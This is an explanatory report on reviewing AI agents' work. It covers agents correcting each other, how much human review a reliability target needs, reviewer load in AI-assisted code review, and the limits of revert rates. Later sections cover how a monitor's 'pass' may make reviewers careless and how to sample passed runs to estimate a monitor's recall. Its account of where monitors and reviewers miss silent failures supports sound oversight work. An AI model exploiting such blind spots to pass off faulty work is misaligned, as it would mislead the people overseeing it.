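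The agents were better at catching errors that could be checked against files, code or calibration data. They found that the scientist had named the wrong data folder, given a value off by a factor of ten, and said that no data existed yet when there were files on the disk. They also caught many of each other's errors, although they all ran mainly on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. A shared model therefore doesn't prevent agents from correcting each other, at least when they have different information. In the second experiment, the lead agent had less room for its earlier messages, and the software condensed them 21 times. The specialists, which had information about their own programs, caught 59% of the lead agent's errors.

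None of these percentages measures recall, because the record contains only errors that someone caught. Many of the corrections were minor. In each experiment, between 32% and 41% only corrected a false statement and required no repair. The results come from one scientist, and a model assigned the labels. Two models from another company fully agreed with 79% and 84% of the corrections as recorded, and a person agreed with 18 of 21.

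The scientist's catches nevertheless suggest that a person's time is well spent looking at the plotted measurements, because a person can notice when they make no physical sense, even if every log entry is in order. A program would be faster at comparing folder names.

### More work than people can review

An organisation can't have experts check everything its agents produce, so it has to decide how much they will review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate how much human review is needed to reach a given level of reliability. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital patients' records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated how confident it was in its answers, and a rule sent the least confident ones to a human reviewer.

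GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly without help, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5% correctly. To meet a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Two agents with similar benchmark accuracy can therefore need different amounts of review, depending on how well their stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

These shares depend on an assumption about the reviewers. The calculation is

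$$\text{reliability} = \text{share passed} \times \text{success rate of passed work} + \text{share reviewed} \times \text{success rate of reviewed work}$$

Chatrath and colleagues didn't have anyone review the answers. They assumed that 90% would be right after review, and chose each rule so that estimated reliability was at least 81%, to leave a margin for chance. If the rules only just met that minimum, about 75% of GPT-5.4's unreviewed answers and 77% of Sonnet 5's were right. That is hardly better than the agents' overall accuracy, so most of the improvement would come from the reviewers' assumed skill rather than the choice of cases. With the same figures, reviewers who were right only 80% of the time would lower the estimated reliability from 81% to about 77% for GPT-5.4 and 78% for Sonnet 5, which would leave little margin above the target.

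He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company as its agents' output grew faster than its number of reviewers. In June 2025, the company set a goal for its developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them completed. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.) The company reached the goal in about ten months. Because the company also grew, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people who reviewed them rose only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

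AI did most of the extra reviewing. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also wrote less when they did review, with the share of pull requests that had a written human comment falling from 39% to 21%. About half received an approval without comment throughout the period. The record doesn't show whether those approvals followed a careful reading or just a quick click.

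Public projects show a similar division of labour. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests that received no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for people's pull requests. But the reviewer is often another AI. In the projects covered by *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), which had pull requests from both people and agents, 71% of the agents' pull requests received a review. Agents alone reviewed 58% of those, people alone 8%, and both 34%. A person therefore left a recorded review on only about 30% of the agents' pull requests, although some people may have read the code without leaving a comment.

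### What an unchanged revert rate means

Developers can revert a change that causes trouble, which restores the previous code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests, even though people reviewed less. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature shortly after a pull request written by AI.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the agents had often broken the product in ways that users noticed at once, the company would probably have reverted more changes. But people revert a change only after someone notices a problem, so the revert rate can't measure silent failures. It could even stay level while quality gets worse, if people also notice a smaller share of the defects.

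Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month, of which 40 are defective, and its developers notice and revert half of the defective ones. The revert rate is 2%, and 20 defects remain. Later the company makes 2,000 changes a month, of which 160 are defective. The developers now read less of the code, so they notice and revert only a quarter of the defective changes, or 40. The revert rate is still 2%, but 120 defects now remain each month.

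The study does not show that this happened, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Even if the true defect rate had stayed the same, tripling the number of changes would triple the number of defects.

Comparisons between agents and people have the same weakness. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) finds that developers in public projects reverted 6.1% of pull requests from Codex, about half the rate for those written by people. Codex may have written better code or had easier tasks, or its users may have examined the results less closely afterwards. Separating these explanations would require testing random samples of accepted pull requests from both groups in the same way.

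### Does a "pass" make reviewers less careful?

When a monitor and a person review the same work, the monitor's verdict may influence the person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes two well-known tendencies that would have this effect. People accept a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, and they agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. People who have to approve one request after another also stop paying close attention. This is a position paper that relies on other people's research, much of it about older kinds of automation, so it doesn't measure how strongly a monitor's "pass" affects someone reviewing an AI agent's work.

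The newer experiments offer only indirect evidence. Every silent defect in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues came with a set of passed checks, and one participant said they had assumed the solution was correct once their own tests and the supplied checks passed. But nobody reviewed the same defects without the passed checks, so the study can't show how many more defects participants would have found that way.

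There is better evidence that a "fail" verdict changes people's minds. When Rosset and colleagues' annotators changed their verdicts after reading the verifier's, they nearly always switched from success to failure. But the verifier had passed few of those runs, so we can learn little from this test about the effect of a "pass".

A direct experiment would give reviewers a mix of failed and correct runs, with a random half of the failures marked "pass". If reviewers caught fewer of the marked failures than the unmarked ones, the difference would measure the harm from the label. None of these studies ran this experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Operators can avoid most of the harm with little effort by having reviewers record their own verdict before they see the monitor's, as Rosset and colleagues did.

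### Three ways to spend limited review time

In the earlier example, the monitor flags 1,140 of 10,000 runs and catches 160 of the 200 silent failures. Suppose the company has time to review 1,140 runs, and assume for now that its reviewers recognise every failure they see. The company could review only the flagged runs, a random sample of all runs, or a mix of flagged and passed runs.

| | Flagged runs reviewed | Passed runs reviewed | Failures found | Of these, missed by the monitor |
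|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged runs only | 1,140 | 0 | 160 | 0 |
| Random sample of all runs | 130 | 1,010 | 23 | 4 or 5 |
| Both | 640 | 500 | 92 | 2 |

Reviewing only the flagged runs finds by far the most failures, but it gives no information about the failures the monitor missed. If the monitor had missed 400 failures instead of 40, its recall would have been 29% instead of 80%. The reviewers would still have seen 1,140 flagged runs with 160 real failures among them, so even a perfect review would not have revealed the difference.

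A sample of 500 passed runs would contain about two failures if the monitor had missed 40, and about 23 if it had missed 400, so it would distinguish the two situations. A random sample of all runs also works, because the monitor passed most of them, but reviewers find few failures for the effort. The calculation by Chatrath and colleagues also requires the success rate of unreviewed work. They could measure it because they had reference answers for all 750 questions. A company has no such answers for its daily work, so it has to check a sample.

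The mixed scheme finds 68 fewer failures than a review of the flagged runs alone. The loss would be smaller if the monitor gave each run a suspicion score, because reviewers could then skip the least suspicious flagged runs. They would still need to check a few of the skipped runs at random to estimate how many flagged runs had failed.

A single sample gives only a rough estimate of recall, as in the earlier example with 1,000 passed runs, but repeated samples make it more precise. If the 10,000 runs are a month's work and the company samples 500 passed runs every month, after a year it will have checked 6,000 and found about 27 failures. The plausible range for recall is then 73% to 86%, if neither the agents nor the monitor has changed much during the year.

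Reviewers who recognise only 39% of failures, as in the coding experiment, will underestimate how often the agents fail. Their estimate of the monitor's recall can still be right, as long as they miss the same share of failures in flagged and passed runs. But suppose they recognise 39% of the failures in flagged runs and only 20% in passed ones, either because the "pass" reassures them or because those failures are harder for people to spot too. A monitor with 80% recall would then appear to have 89%. Mixing the two kinds of run in one queue, with the monitor's verdicts hidden, keeps a "pass" from reassuring reviewers but doesn't make the failures easier to spot.

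False alarms by the reviewers are just as serious, because failures are rare among passed runs. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of correct runs, a sample of 500 will produce about five false alarms and two real failures, and the company will conclude that the monitor missed about 130 failures instead of 40. A second person should therefore check each suspected failure against independent evidence, which takes little time for only seven runs.
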